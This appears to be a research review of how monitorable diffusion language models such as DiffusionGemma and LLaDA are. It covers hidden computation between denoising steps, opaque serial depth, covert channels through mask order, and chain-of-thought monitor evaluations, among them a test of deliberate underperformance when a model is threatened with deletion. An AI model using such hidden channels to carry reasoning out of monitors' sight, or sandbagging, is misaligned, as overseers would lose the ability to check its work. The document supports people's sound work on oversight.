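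The correlation doesn't show that late settling and dependence on the reasoning cause each other. Difficulty could cause both, since a hard problem takes more steps and is also easier to disrupt. If the answer stays the same after damage to the reasoning, the model can reach it without the damaged words, but it may still have used them in the original run.

Autoregressive models can also settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tests for this by replacing the reasoning with ellipses, and by substituting misleading reasoning to see whether the model keeps its earlier answer or switches to the one the text implies. The damage test on DiffusionGemma was not repeated on Gemma, so it can't show whether diffusion makes after-the-fact reasoning more common. Engels and colleagues list its frequency in DiffusionGemma as an open question.

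### What the block boundary rules out

How useful the written reasoning is as evidence depends on whether it shares a block with the answer. If DiffusionGemma finishes the reasoning in one block and gives the answer in the next, the answer's token can't have influenced the reasoning. The model may still have been likely to give that answer before it wrote the reasoning, as can happen with an autoregressive model.

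This means the finished answer can't have influenced the reasoning, but an earlier draft of it could have. DiffusionGemma might place an answer near the end of the first canvas, begin to write reasoning that fits it, and then overwrite the answer with more reasoning when it runs out of room. The same answer could then appear in the second canvas as if for the first time. Engels and colleagues don't report such a case, but the standard sampler doesn't prevent it.

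In LLaDA, the leaning towards an answer can also form at the masked positions of later blocks. Within a single pass, lower layers could form a guess there, and higher layers could use it to choose the reasoning. Li and colleagues found that these guesses are often right long before the sampler reaches those positions. The guess disappears after each pass, but the network can form it again on the next one. In BD3-LM and DiffusionGemma, any such guess has to form within the reasoning's own block or before it.

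When the reasoning and the answer share a block, the boundary doesn't help at all. If the answer is at position $a$ in the response and blocks contain $L$ tokens, the number of earlier tokens in the answer's block is

$$(a-1) \bmod L$$

A typical GSM8K solution from DiffusionGemma is about 190 tokens long, and an answer at position 190 shares its canvas with all 189 tokens before it. An answer at position 300 shares the second canvas with 43 earlier tokens, and the other 256 were certainly settled before it. If answers are equally likely to fall anywhere in a canvas, an average of 127.5 earlier tokens share it. With blocks of 32 tokens, the average is 15.5. These tokens come just before the answer, where a solution usually has its last calculation.

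Suppose a canvas ends with "The squares run from 21² to 28², so there are 8." In one run, the model settles the two squares first and works out the count from them. In another, it settles "8" first and then finds squares to match. Both runs produce the same sentence, and running the model over it again or corrupting it would not show which run it came from.

A denoising log would show whether the answer settled before the reasoning. Engels and colleagues suggest that if an answer converges in a single step and the explanation takes many more, the model probably used a shallower heuristic than the explanation implies. This is a reasonable suspicion, but not proof. On the simplest sums in ReasonOrderQA, LLaDA's answers also settled well before the list of numbers, and they were almost always right.

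## What does the model use inside a block that never reaches the finished text?

DiffusionGemma sometimes uses words or probabilities that are gone by the time it finishes a canvas. Researchers observed this in the model's predictions in the "Gold" task and in two kinds of "smearing". In a palindrome and a letter puzzle, they also changed the probabilities and measured the effect. These are selected examples, and nobody has measured how often this happens in ordinary use.

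### A digit that turns into "Gold"

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, where each term is computed from earlier ones, and to replace any 3 in the units place with the word "Gold". The model needs the 3 to compute later terms but must not leave it in the finished text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's larger models, can't do this task without a chain of thought.

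DiffusionGemma sometimes can. With the ordinary Fibonacci numbers, a successful run might go like this (the numbers are an illustration, but the order of events is the one Engels and colleagues saw):

| Stage | Most likely text |
|---|---|
| Early | 1, 1, 2, 3, followed by unsettled positions |
| Middle | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 |
| Finished | 1, 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21 |

Engels and colleagues call this intermediate-context reasoning. The finished line doesn't show the 3 that the model had in fourth place while it worked out the 5 and the 8. A reader can recover the 3 in this task because the prompt gives the rule. In the road sign, the model replaced "Fog" with "Ice" after writing the advice, and no such rule would let a reader recover "Fog".

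Engels and colleagues describe the 3 as causally necessary for the correct later terms. The timing is consistent with this, but they report no test in which they changed the digit. Such a test could replace the 3 with a 4 halfway through and check whether the later terms change too.

It's also unclear whether the 3 was ever on the canvas. The displays for this case show the network's most likely tokens, not the ones the sampler accepted. If the sampler rejected that position, the canvas held a random token there, and the 3 could have reached the next step only through the self-conditioning vector. A log of the canvas alone would then not include the 3.

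In some runs the replacement fails because "gold" becomes the second or third most likely token but never the most likely, so the 3 stays. Engels and colleagues suspect that this is the same lock-in that can prevent the model from correcting an early answer.

### Words without a settled place

A word can be almost certain to appear in a block before its position is settled. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing, and they saw it when they asked the model for a function that classifies sequences of balanced brackets. The word "bracket" was bound to appear in the docstring, the description at the top of the function. For a while, the model gave it some probability at many neighbouring positions, and it spread the line break even more widely. The finished docstring doesn't show that "bracket" was likely before the sentence around it had formed.

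Suppose "bracket" has a probability of 30%, 40% and 30% at three neighbouring positions. If the sampler drew all three tokens separately and kept them, the word would appear once on average, because the probabilities add up to 100%, but it would be missing 29% of the time and appear at least twice 26% of the time. The entropy rule prevents most of these errors. Each position has an entropy of at least 0.61, far above the limit of 0.1, so the sampler can accept at most one of the three per step. It may well accept none, and then the canvas holds random tokens at all three positions and only the vectors carry "bracket" forward.

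Engels and colleagues saw no smearing when the model wrote out a Collatz sequence, in which an even number is followed by half its value and an odd number by three times its value plus one. The model can't predict a number before it has the previous one, so it has no prediction to spread out. This suggests that smearing is rarer in strictly step-by-step reasoning, where the order matters most to a reader.

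Sequence smearing affects a whole stretch of text. In the squares example, the even split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer at step 3 gave every later word two possible places, as in this simplified version:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit version | 9 | squares | between | 400 |
| Two-digit version | 1 | 2 | squares | between |

If each position is split evenly and the sampler draws the four tokens separately, it gets one of the two coherent versions only one time in eight. An observer who reads the predictions has a similar problem, because the probabilities show "squares" or "2" at position 2 and "between" or "squares" at position 3, but not which words belong together. Here the observer can work it out because one version is the other shifted by one position. The finished text has a one-digit answer and no sign of the longer version.

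Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search, a decoding method that extends several candidate texts at once and drops the weaker ones. They find it somewhat concerning, since it might be hard to reconstruct the alternatives a model had considered. But they saw the model use it only for spacing. They think the model might also hold two sequences with quite different meanings, but found no convincing evidence that it does.

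Google DeepMind's technical report cites this research and the study of acceptance order to support a stronger conclusion, that the model keeps its "algorithmic transparency" because the self-conditioning vectors can be mapped to readable tokens. Engels and colleagues use that term more strictly, to mean that someone can reconstruct how the model got from one state to the next. A person could read every state in the squares example and still not know why the model dropped the two-digit version. In their summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, they still consider the model less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models.

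### Changing the probabilities

Other researchers tested whether the less likely candidates affect what the model writes. They asked DiffusionGemma for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words are in the same order forwards and backwards. For the first few denoising steps, the canvas read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." It then changed to "All for one and one for all" and stayed that way.

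The first sentence isn't a palindrome, since it begins "all fall leaves" when read backwards. The model replaced this failed attempt with a correct one, and only the correct one appears in the finished text.

While the canvas still showed the sentence about leaves, the probability of the other sentence's words was rising from almost zero. When the researchers removed that probability from a certain step onwards, the model no longer switched to the other sentence, so the switch depended on the growing alternative. Because the removal continued for the rest of the run, the test can't show when the alternative became strong enough to replace the sentence about leaves.

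These two sentences differ in meaning, not just in spacing, so the palindrome is closer than the squares example to what Engels and colleagues were looking for. But one sentence replaced the other within a few steps, which is weaker evidence than a model developing two different arguments side by side would be. The researchers had also looked for a task in which a less likely candidate would take over.

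In the letter puzzle, DiffusionGemma had to write any capital letter from A to W, followed by the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, it wrote "G, J". The researchers paused a run partway through and raised the probability of another letter at the first position, though not enough to overtake G. When they boosted H, the model's answer at the second position changed from J to K at the next step. Averaged over several random seeds, boosting a letter mainly raised the probability of the letter three places after it.

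If "G, K" remained at the end of a run, a reader would see a simple counting error and could not tell that H had caused it.

The researchers also added several letters at once. The probabilities of all the matching answers rose together more often than they would by chance, so the model seems able to shift several letters in parallel.

They suggest a simple explanation. If the network represents letters as points on a circle, moving three places is a rotation, and rotating a mixture gives the same result as rotating each part and then mixing:

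$$R(0.6\,G + 0.4\,H) = 0.6\,R(G) + 0.4\,R(H) = 0.6\,J + 0.4\,K$$

The model would need no separate calculation for each candidate. Absolute value doesn't work this way, because the average of −2 and 2 is 0, which has an absolute value of 0, while the average of their absolute values is 2. Tripling a letter's position doesn't either, because tripling an angle is not a rotation by a fixed amount. The researchers found no significant effect for multiplication or absolute value, which fits the explanation. However, the model may just be bad at those tasks, and the experiment didn't test for the circle directly.

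The letter puzzle shows that DiffusionGemma can respond to a less likely candidate when someone strengthens it, but not that the model uses such candidates on its own. The palindrome is better evidence that it does, because the competing sentence arose without any help.

### Which of these could happen in LLaDA?

With its standard sampler, LLaDA can't revise accepted tokens as DiffusionGemma can, and it has no self-conditioning. A model can have one of these features without the other, so a developer could build a masked model with self-conditioning.

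| Case | What DiffusionGemma uses | In LLaDA with its standard sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 3 becomes "Gold" | revision if the 3 was on the canvas, self-conditioning if it was not | possible only if the sampler never accepts the 3 |
| Token smearing | predictions at several positions, which self-conditioning passes on | possible, but each pass has to produce the predictions again |
| Sequence smearing | two versions in the predictions, which self-conditioning passes on | possible until the sampler accepts tokens that fit only one version |
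| Palindrome switch | revision and self-conditioning | possible only where the words are still masked |
| Letter puzzle | self-conditioning | no vector for researchers to alter |

LLaDA could do something like the "Gold" task within a single pass. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that masked positions have internal representations that other positions can attend to. The paper calls these positions latent tokens and suggests that they may act as intermediate reasoning steps. LLaDA might represent a 3 at a masked position in its lower layers, use it in higher layers to predict the next term, and fill the position with "Gold" many steps later. A log of accepted tokens would never contain the 3. The architecture makes this possible, but researchers have not reported seeing it.

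LLaDA makes some predictions that don't appear in its finished text. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) checked its predicted answer at every step on GSM8K, using responses of 128 tokens and 64 steps. The final answer was right on 68.5% of problems, but the right answer appeared at some step on 80.5%. In one example, the model predicted the correct answer, 25, at step 55 but finished with 2.

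Wang and colleagues say that the model overwrites correct answers. With the standard sampler, it can overwrite only predictions that the sampler hasn't yet accepted. The 80.5% figure is also inflated, because a model that switches between several answers over 64 steps has many chances to hit the right one. When Wang and colleagues chose the answer by a vote over the predictions from all the steps, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. So the model does lose correct answers, but they are hard to recognise without knowing the solution.

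In LLaDA, a prediction that the sampler does not accept has no direct effect on the next step. It can matter only if it influences a token that the sampler accepts in the same pass.

LLaDA also shows an effect related to token smearing, but with a different outcome. In *Reconsidering Positional Supervision in Masked Diffusion Language Model Training*, Ye, Kudo and colleagues (2026) looked for accepted tokens that the network later predicted one position to the left or right instead. They found at least one in 342 of 750 responses (45.6%). If such cases were scattered at random over the 1,024 positions of each response, they would affect only about one token in 1,700.

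DiffusionGemma can move a misplaced word until the canvas is finished, but LLaDA has to fit the rest of the text around it. On average, the sampler accepted these tokens about halfway through the response, and the network's preference shifted to another position when the response was 72% complete. The finished text contains the misplaced word but no record of that later preference.

Ye and colleagues tested whether a shift of one position matters by swapping accepted tokens with neighbouring masks at ten points during decoding. When they moved only 1% of the tokens, a judge model preferred the undisturbed response well over half the time. The test shows that later text depends on the exact positions of earlier tokens, but it doesn't measure how much harm naturally misplaced tokens do.

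One remedy is to train the model to write blank "slack" tokens that can absorb small shifts, and to remove the blanks after decoding. This improved LLaDA's results on all four open-ended writing benchmarks tested. Because the blanks are removed, the text a user receives leaves out tokens that the network had as input while it chose the words around them.

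## How much hidden computation fits between two readable points?

DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors carry results from the top layer back to the bottom layer without going through written tokens, so the model can continue a calculation for up to 48 steps before any of the text is final. Opaque serial depth measures how long such a hidden calculation can get. Published estimates put DiffusionGemma's depth at 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model it started from, if nobody can read what passes from one step to the next, and at 1.1 times if somebody can.

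### How to measure depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah measure hidden computation by counting elementary operations. Counting layers would be simpler, but "layer" is a loose term, and an attention layer involves more consecutive operations than a plain linear one. They describe a network as a circuit in which each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from an input to an output, so operations that can run in parallel with that path don't add to the depth.

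The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations that have to follow one another | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply the input by a weight, apply the ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply, add four numbers, apply the ReLU | 4 |
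| Output | multiply, add four numbers | 3 |

The depths add up to 9. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two results. Eight numbers take three rounds and a million take twenty. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up, so a much wider network needs only a slightly deeper circuit.

Many circuits can compute the same function $f$, and the definition uses the shallowest:

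$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{\text{circuits } K}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } K} \text{length}(P)$$

The circuits must be of reasonable size, since otherwise a table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit for any function. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real language model is probably intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the computation that avoids every point a person can read. In an autoregressive model, every token is such a point, so the longest path covers a single pass through the network.

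Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, some problems, including certain kinds of planning, have no shallow circuit of reasonable size. A model with little hidden depth would therefore have to write down part of its work to solve such a problem.

### Steps matter more than block length

For an autoregressive transformer with $L$ layers, $N$ tokens of context and activations of $D$ numbers, the opaque serial depth is

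$$O\big(L(\log N + \log D)\big)$$

The $O$ means the formula omits constant factors. Within a layer, the network has to sum over the $D$ numbers of an activation and, in attention, over the $N$ tokens it attends to. Each sum contributes a logarithm to the depth, and the layers run one after another, so their depths add. For Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out by hand a depth bound of $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 N$, so doubling the context adds only 20.

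Engels and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a canvas of $C$ tokens and $T$ denoising steps, if nobody can read the states between the steps:

$$O\big(T\cdot L(\log N + \log D + \log C)\big)$$

Doubling the number of steps doubles the hidden depth. The length of the canvas matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm: doubling DiffusionGemma's canvas to 512 tokens, with the same number of steps, adds one round to the sum over the canvas in each layer.

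Longer blocks may need more steps. A sampler that accepts two tokens per step needs 16 steps for a block of 32 tokens and 128 for a block of 256. But DiffusionGemma usually needs only about twelve steps for its 256-token block, so its block size is a poor guide to its hidden depth. Reinforcement learning that reduced the number of steps also reduced that depth.

DiffusionGemma's longest hidden stretch is 48 passes, however long the response, because every canvas starts from finished text and with its vectors at zero. Models with a continuous latent chain of thought, such as COCONUT, instead feed their final activations straight back into the network without writing tokens, so a thousand such steps have the depth of a thousand passes.

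A decoder that overlaps canvases could remove that limit. If it keeps the vectors from each canvas's early draft when that canvas becomes the current one, a hidden path could run from the drafts of one canvas to those of the next, through the entire response, without passing through finished text.

DiffusionGemma can hide a longer calculation between two points in the finished text, but it does less step-by-step computation in total. For 256 tokens, an autoregressive model makes 256 consecutive passes with a readable token after each, while DiffusionGemma typically makes about twelve, plus one to encode the result. A problem that needs hundreds of dependent passes would therefore take it several canvases.

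### The figures for DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues calculated the depths with a program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had released, using a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | What counts as readable | Upper bound on depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | every token | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, 48 steps | the prompt and the finished canvas | 608,016 | 28.6 |
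| DiffusionGemma, one step | also the state after every step | 23,571 | 1.1 |

DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so Engels and colleagues expect its usual depth to be about a third of its depth at 48 steps. The published depths for one step and 48 steps differ by 584,445, which is exactly 47 times 12,435, so each step appears to add 12,435 to a fixed amount of 11,136. That gives a slightly closer estimate of about 160,000 for 12 steps and 210,000 for 16, or between 7.6 and 9.9 times the depth of Gemma 4.

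These multiples may be too low because of how the program counts depth. Both models use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many small sub-networks. In DiffusionGemma, each token uses 8 of 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share. For efficiency, the software sorts the tokens by expert and then restores their order. This sorting adds nothing to the model's reasoning, but the program includes it in the depth. That is probably why Gemma 4 26B A4B has a counted depth of 21,235, while the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has no experts, has 13,750.

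The program probably inflates the figure for Gemma 4 more than the figure for each denoising step, because the Gemma 4 calculation covers 256,000 tokens, while a step has only 256 to sort. The formulas leave out the sorting and make DiffusionGemma roughly $T$ times as deep as Gemma 4, or 48 times at most and 12 to 16 times in ordinary use.

Absolute depths depend even more on the counting rules. For Gemma 3 1B, the program gives 5,728 and the hand calculation by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives 4,490. Sheffield and colleagues, who count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation, get 1,954 for the same model. They recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, calculated in the same way.

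A twelvefold increase would be large by historical standards. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling makes transformers about 22% deeper each year, and at that rate the increase would take more than twelve years. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computation graphs of the company's present models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth.

A deep network doesn't necessarily do deep reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues count DeepSeek-V4-Pro as far deeper than similar models, but 12,200 levels of its depth come from repeatedly rescaling sets of sixteen numbers. This rescaling has no learned parameters and can't contain dangerous reasoning. They consider its effect on the total a flaw in their measure.

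Denoising steps could also add depth without adding much reasoning. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) extends earlier results about transformers' limited serial capacity, and argues that many iterations of a diffusion model need not add usable serial computation. For example, a model might spend twelve steps only becoming more confident in its first guess. DiffusionGemma's occasional success on the "Gold" task suggests that its steps do sometimes help, but how much is an open question. Engels and colleagues propose testing the model without a chain of thought on problems that need many dependent steps.

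### Translating the vectors into words

The lower figure, 1.1 times the depth of Gemma 4, holds only if a person can read the state after every step. The canvas is easy to read, but the self-conditioning vectors are harder. Each vector is a weighted average of token embeddings, so a researcher can list the tokens with the most weight as a possible translation.

Such a list is an adequate translation only if the model can work without the rest of the vector. Engels and colleagues tested this by removing the less likely tokens from every vector, at every position and every step. In one version they kept the eight most likely tokens, and in another all tokens above a given probability. They left the probabilities of the kept tokens unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, so that it no longer favoured any of them.

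Suppose the network gives "Ice" 60%, "Fog" 36% and "Snow" 2%, with the last 2% spread over other tokens. With a threshold of 3%, "Ice" and "Fog" keep their shares. "Snow" gets the same tiny share as "lamp" and the rest of the vocabulary, so the vector passed to the next step no longer shows that "Snow" was a candidate.

DiffusionGemma performed as well as before when the researchers kept only eight tokens per position, and also when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. They tested it on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and allowed it to write out its reasoning. Performance tended to fall when they kept fewer tokens. They note that the remaining probability, which was spread evenly, is unlike anything in the model's training, so the test may exaggerate how much the model needs the missing tokens.

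The cut-down vector still contains the words' weights as well as the words. In the letter puzzle, a change in those weights was enough to change the answer, so a usable denoising log would have to include the probabilities.

The test also shows what the model doesn't need, though the model may normally use it anyway. In the standard version, the less likely tokens still enter the vectors and could influence the next step. A developer who wants to rule that out can run the restricted version, apparently without reducing performance on these benchmarks. Engels and colleagues leave open whether the restriction does harm on particular problems.

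### What the words are

A list of words isn't much use if the words have nothing to do with the text. Engels and colleagues therefore checked how the likely tokens related to the finished response. They ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and let it write up to four canvases for each. They switched off early stopping, so that every canvas went through all 48 steps, and sorted the tokens at each position and step into five categories. The examples here are invented and refer to the first word of "Ice ahead, so drive slowly":

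| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| The token that ends up at this position | "Ice" |
| A token that ends up within ten positions of it | "slowly" |
| A token similar to the one that ends up here | "Snow" |
| A token similar to one that ends up nearby | "slower" |
| Anything else | "lamp" |

Two tokens counted as similar if one was among the other's fifty nearest neighbours in Gemma 4 31B's embeddings. The researchers ignored positions with end-of-text tokens.

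With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fell into one of the first four categories, even at the earliest steps. (One caption in the paper gives the threshold as 0.3, but the text and the other experiments use 0.03.) The top-eight rule produced many tokens in the last category, especially late in the process. Once the model assigns almost all the probability to "Ice", the other seven tokens are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues are still concerned about these tokens because they can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The 3% threshold removes most of them without reducing performance, so it gives the cleaner log.

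A token picked at random would rarely fit any of the categories, even though they look broad. There are at most 21 finished tokens within ten positions on either side, and with fifty neighbours each they cover at most 1,071 tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. But commas and words such as "the" are likely to match something nearby whatever the model is doing. The study doesn't compare its result with the match rate for other plausible English text.

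A bigger limitation is that readers who have only the finished text still can't see the calculation between two finished canvases. The classification counts "Fog" as explained if it is a close enough neighbour of "Ice", even though the finished sign doesn't mention "Fog". In the squares example, the wrong answer 9 would probably count as similar to the final 8. So the results suggest that someone who has the intermediate states could make sense of most of them, but not that a reader could work them out from the response. The 1.1 figure applies to a log of those states, which may not have been kept.

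### Down to a single token

Other researchers repeated the truncation test and traced much of the loss at stricter settings to the sampler. With its vectors cut down, the model often fell into a loop, writing the same token over and over without reaching an answer. They then made three changes to the sampler:

| Setting | Standard | Gentler version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of steps | 48 | 96 |
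| Temperature, first to last step | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy limit for accepting tokens | 0.1 | 0.02 |

With these settings, DiffusionGemma largely kept its performance even when each vector contained only the most likely token. The researchers conclude that the truncated vectors had probably put the model in conditions it wasn't trained for, and that it didn't need the missing probabilities to solve the problems.

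The gentler sampler makes the states easier to read, since one word per position is much easier to follow than eight. But it also allows twice as many steps, which could double the depth of hidden computation if the states turned out to be unreadable. It is also slower, and Google DeepMind built the model for speed.

Even with a one-token vector, DiffusionGemma passes on more than its canvas. A log must still include both the canvas and the vector, because the canvas holds only random tokens at the positions the sampler rejects. The result also describes average performance on reasoning benchmarks, but the palindrome switch depended on words that were not yet the most likely.

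### A standard that applies before training

Sheffield and colleagues, by contrast, classify DiffusionGemma as having high hidden depth. They use the same basic definition but don't let a developer count a point as readable just because researchers have found a way to translate it. The point must also meet conditions on training and output set in advance. They call such points "natural-language-rooted" and the measure "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth", or NLS depth.

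DiffusionGemma's vectors fail the conditions because they mix several tokens. The conditions rule out adding to the set of possible outputs, and a blend of 60% "Ice" and 40% "Fog" isn't a token in the vocabulary. Summing the embeddings of several sampled tokens also fails, because ordinary text never contains such a sum. Even the one-token version would probably fail for the same reason, since the network still adds the vector to the embedding of whatever token is on the canvas.

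Edit-based models such as the Levenshtein Transformer insert and delete words in their own drafts, so later steps can erase what earlier steps relied on. But every step takes in text and outputs text, and the model uses the words as it did in pre-training, so Sheffield and colleagues judge that this editing doesn't increase NLS depth. They judge the same of diffusion models that pass only tokens and masks between steps, and name LLaDA and Dream as examples.

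The two groups disagree mainly about what kind of evidence should count. Engels and colleagues examined a finished model, DiffusionGemma, and found that they could translate most of what it passed on. Sheffield and colleagues want a measure that a company can apply before it commits to an architecture, when there is no model to examine. They welcome the work on DiffusionGemma but doubt that such methods can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect the methods to work less well on larger models.

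Engels and colleagues share some of these doubts. They say their argument is not airtight, and warn that calling a translated vector "interpretable" has a higher risk of passing off deceptive reasoning as harmless than calling ordinary text interpretable. They also attribute their results to particular features of DiffusionGemma, such as how it builds its vectors from word embeddings. A future model might pass on its activations in another form, or be trained with so much reinforcement learning that the vectors drift from their original meanings.

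Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues did their work, has proposed a procedure that uses both kinds of evidence. Companies would publish how they identify architectures that could make monitoring harder, with opaque serial depth as the baseline measure. They would also state what evidence, such as stress test results, would convince them that an architecture flagged this way is not harder to monitor. Under such a policy, the company would flag DiffusionGemma because of its vectors, and could use the truncation tests as part of its case that the model is not harder to monitor.

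NLS depth is also lenient in that it ignores how orderly the intermediate text is. ProSeCo, which lets a masked model rewrite finished blocks with a draft of later ones in view, passes only tokens from step to step, so its NLS depth should be low by the same criteria. But its finished text does not show the order in which the model wrote it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. A readable point is a snapshot of the computation, and a diffusion model can have as many snapshots as an autoregressive one and still lose the explanation that a chain of thought gives by going through an argument in order.

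Sheffield and colleagues suspect that diffusion models will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, particularly after a lot of reinforcement learning. They therefore consider a stricter rule that would let a model produce only one token, or a small number of tokens, per pass. They think a sentence at a time would be fine and 10,000 tokens would be worrying, and a canvas of 256 tokens falls between the two. They left the rule out of their main definition because they don't expect it to make much difference at present. They also mention the counterargument that a model allowed to write very little at each step has more reason to pack hidden meanings into its words.

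### When only tokens pass between steps

LLaDA passes only tokens and masks from one step to the next, so there are no vectors to translate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that, if those tokens count as readable, a diffusion process with any number of steps has the opaque serial depth of a single pass. An approximate cache doesn't change this, because a stored result re-enters the network at the layer where it would have been used anyway and can only pass to higher layers from there.

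Whether anyone can follow the calculation then depends on what has survived. In plain masked diffusion, the sampler never changes an accepted token, so every word that one step passed to another is still in the finished text. The reader has all the intermediate results and lacks only their order. For a block of 32 tokens that the sampler fills two at a time, there are

$$\frac{32!}{2^{16}} \approx 4 \times 10^{30}$$

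possible orders. Picking out the right one takes about 102 bits of information. A simple log that gives each token's step number, from 1 to 16, needs 4 bits per token, or 16 bytes for the block.

Those missing bits could in principle matter to the model's reasoning as well as to the reader. The network can see which positions are still masked, and its confidence helps determine which ones the sampler fills. A model could therefore use the pattern of masks to pass up to 102 bits per block from earlier steps to later ones, and none of those bits would appear in the finished text. No one has reported a model that does this, but the 16-byte log would be enough to look for it.

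If the sampler can withdraw or replace tokens, the log has to be more detailed, because an intermediate result may disappear from the text. LLaDA 2.1 still passes only tokens from one step to the next, and the ruling on edit-based generation suggests that it too has a low NLS depth. But a reader would need a record of each replacement to find a word that the model used and then overwrote.

DiffusionGemma needs the most storage. At 18 bits per token, a finished canvas takes 576 bytes, and copies of the canvas after each of twelve steps take about 7 kilobytes. Storing the eight most likely tokens for every position in those copies, each with a 16-bit probability, takes another 104 kilobytes. The 3% threshold would reduce that considerably, because most positions have only one or two candidates above it once the text begins to settle.

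## What can a monitor catch, with and without the denoising steps?

Saving intermediate states is worthwhile only if they let a monitor catch more than it could from the finished text. On the published tests, monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma's finished text as with Gemma 4's, but DiffusionGemma's responses spanned many canvases. Most of the evidence on the denoising steps themselves comes from LLaDA, where probes that read every step detect harmful requests somewhat better than probes that read only the last.

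### How to test a monitor on finished text

Guan and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), introduced a set of evaluations that measure how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what the model writes. In each one, the tester knows something about the model's behaviour that the monitor has to work out. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, ran six of these evaluations on twelve models and describe how they work:

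- In an intervention evaluation, the tester changes the prompt and checks whether the answer changes too. For example, the model gets a GPQA science question once as it stands and once with a hint about the answer. The monitor then has to judge from the reasoning whether the hint had an influence.
- A process evaluation uses problems with a few known routes to the solution. Some GPQA physics questions come with a list of the theorems that each route requires. The monitor names the theorems the model applied, and the test counts how many correct responses show at least one complete route.
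- An outcome evaluation asks the monitor to predict a property of the final response. In Flaky Tools, the model gets a question about a chart, but the image is missing. The monitor has to predict whether the model will admit this or give a misleading answer.

The main score combines two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. The g-mean is their geometric mean, and some papers report its square:

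$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others has a g-mean² of 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because its specificity is zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

### DiffusionGemma compared with Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 through the twelve datasets that Guan and colleagues had released. The monitor read the full response, including the reasoning and the answer. The two models came out similarly monitorable, but only six of the datasets allowed a comparison:

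| Kind of evaluation | Datasets run | Usable for the comparison | Reason for leaving out the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 9 | 4 | at least one model reacted too little to the change in the prompt |
| Process | 2 | 2 | |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | DiffusionGemma never gave a misleading answer |

Leaving these datasets out was reasonable, since a monitor can't detect a hint's influence if the hint had none. But it removed the tests closest to deliberate deception. These included Flaky Tools and a dataset that tests whether the model gives wrong answers on purpose when told it will be deleted for showing advanced knowledge of dangerous weapons. The six remaining datasets test whether a monitor can spot a hint, a user's opinion or a theorem.

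Similar scores also mean little on a test where nearly every model scores about the same. On the physics questions, all twelve models that Van Deventer and colleagues tested scored between 0.87 and 0.96. On a set of moral judgments, where the prompt suggests a wrong verdict, they all scored between 0 and 0.22. Scores varied much more on GPQA questions with hints, from 0.18 to 0.91. (Their monitor did not see the final answer, so these scores are not directly comparable with those for DiffusionGemma.) The hint datasets, which are three of the six, are therefore probably the most informative part of the comparison between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4.

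DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter reasoning than Gemma 4 on every evaluation. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so this difference should have made DiffusionGemma harder to monitor. Engels and colleagues couldn't correct for the difference because developers can't set how long either model reasons.

The most serious limitation is that the responses spanned many canvases. Because DiffusionGemma writes its canvases in order, a monitor that reads ten of them can follow the argument from one to the next, even if the order within each canvas is lost. The result doesn't show how monitorable DiffusionGemma is within a single canvas, where Engels and colleagues say it could be much less monitorable. They propose new evaluations in which the model reasons in fewer than 256 tokens.

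Such a test would need to compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on the same problems, with reasoning of about the same length. Problems that a model can solve in 256 tokens tend to be easier, and even an autoregressive model may not need its written reasoning on easy problems. A low score for DiffusionGemma would therefore mean little unless Gemma 4 scored higher.

Even a single-canvas version of these evaluations might miss what diffusion changes, because they barely depend on order. A monitor passes if it finds the hint or the theorem anywhere in the text. If DiffusionGemma took the answer from a hint, wrote it down, and then added a line above it mentioning the hint, the monitor would still pass. A model can therefore be highly monitorable by this measure and still leave a poor sequential record.

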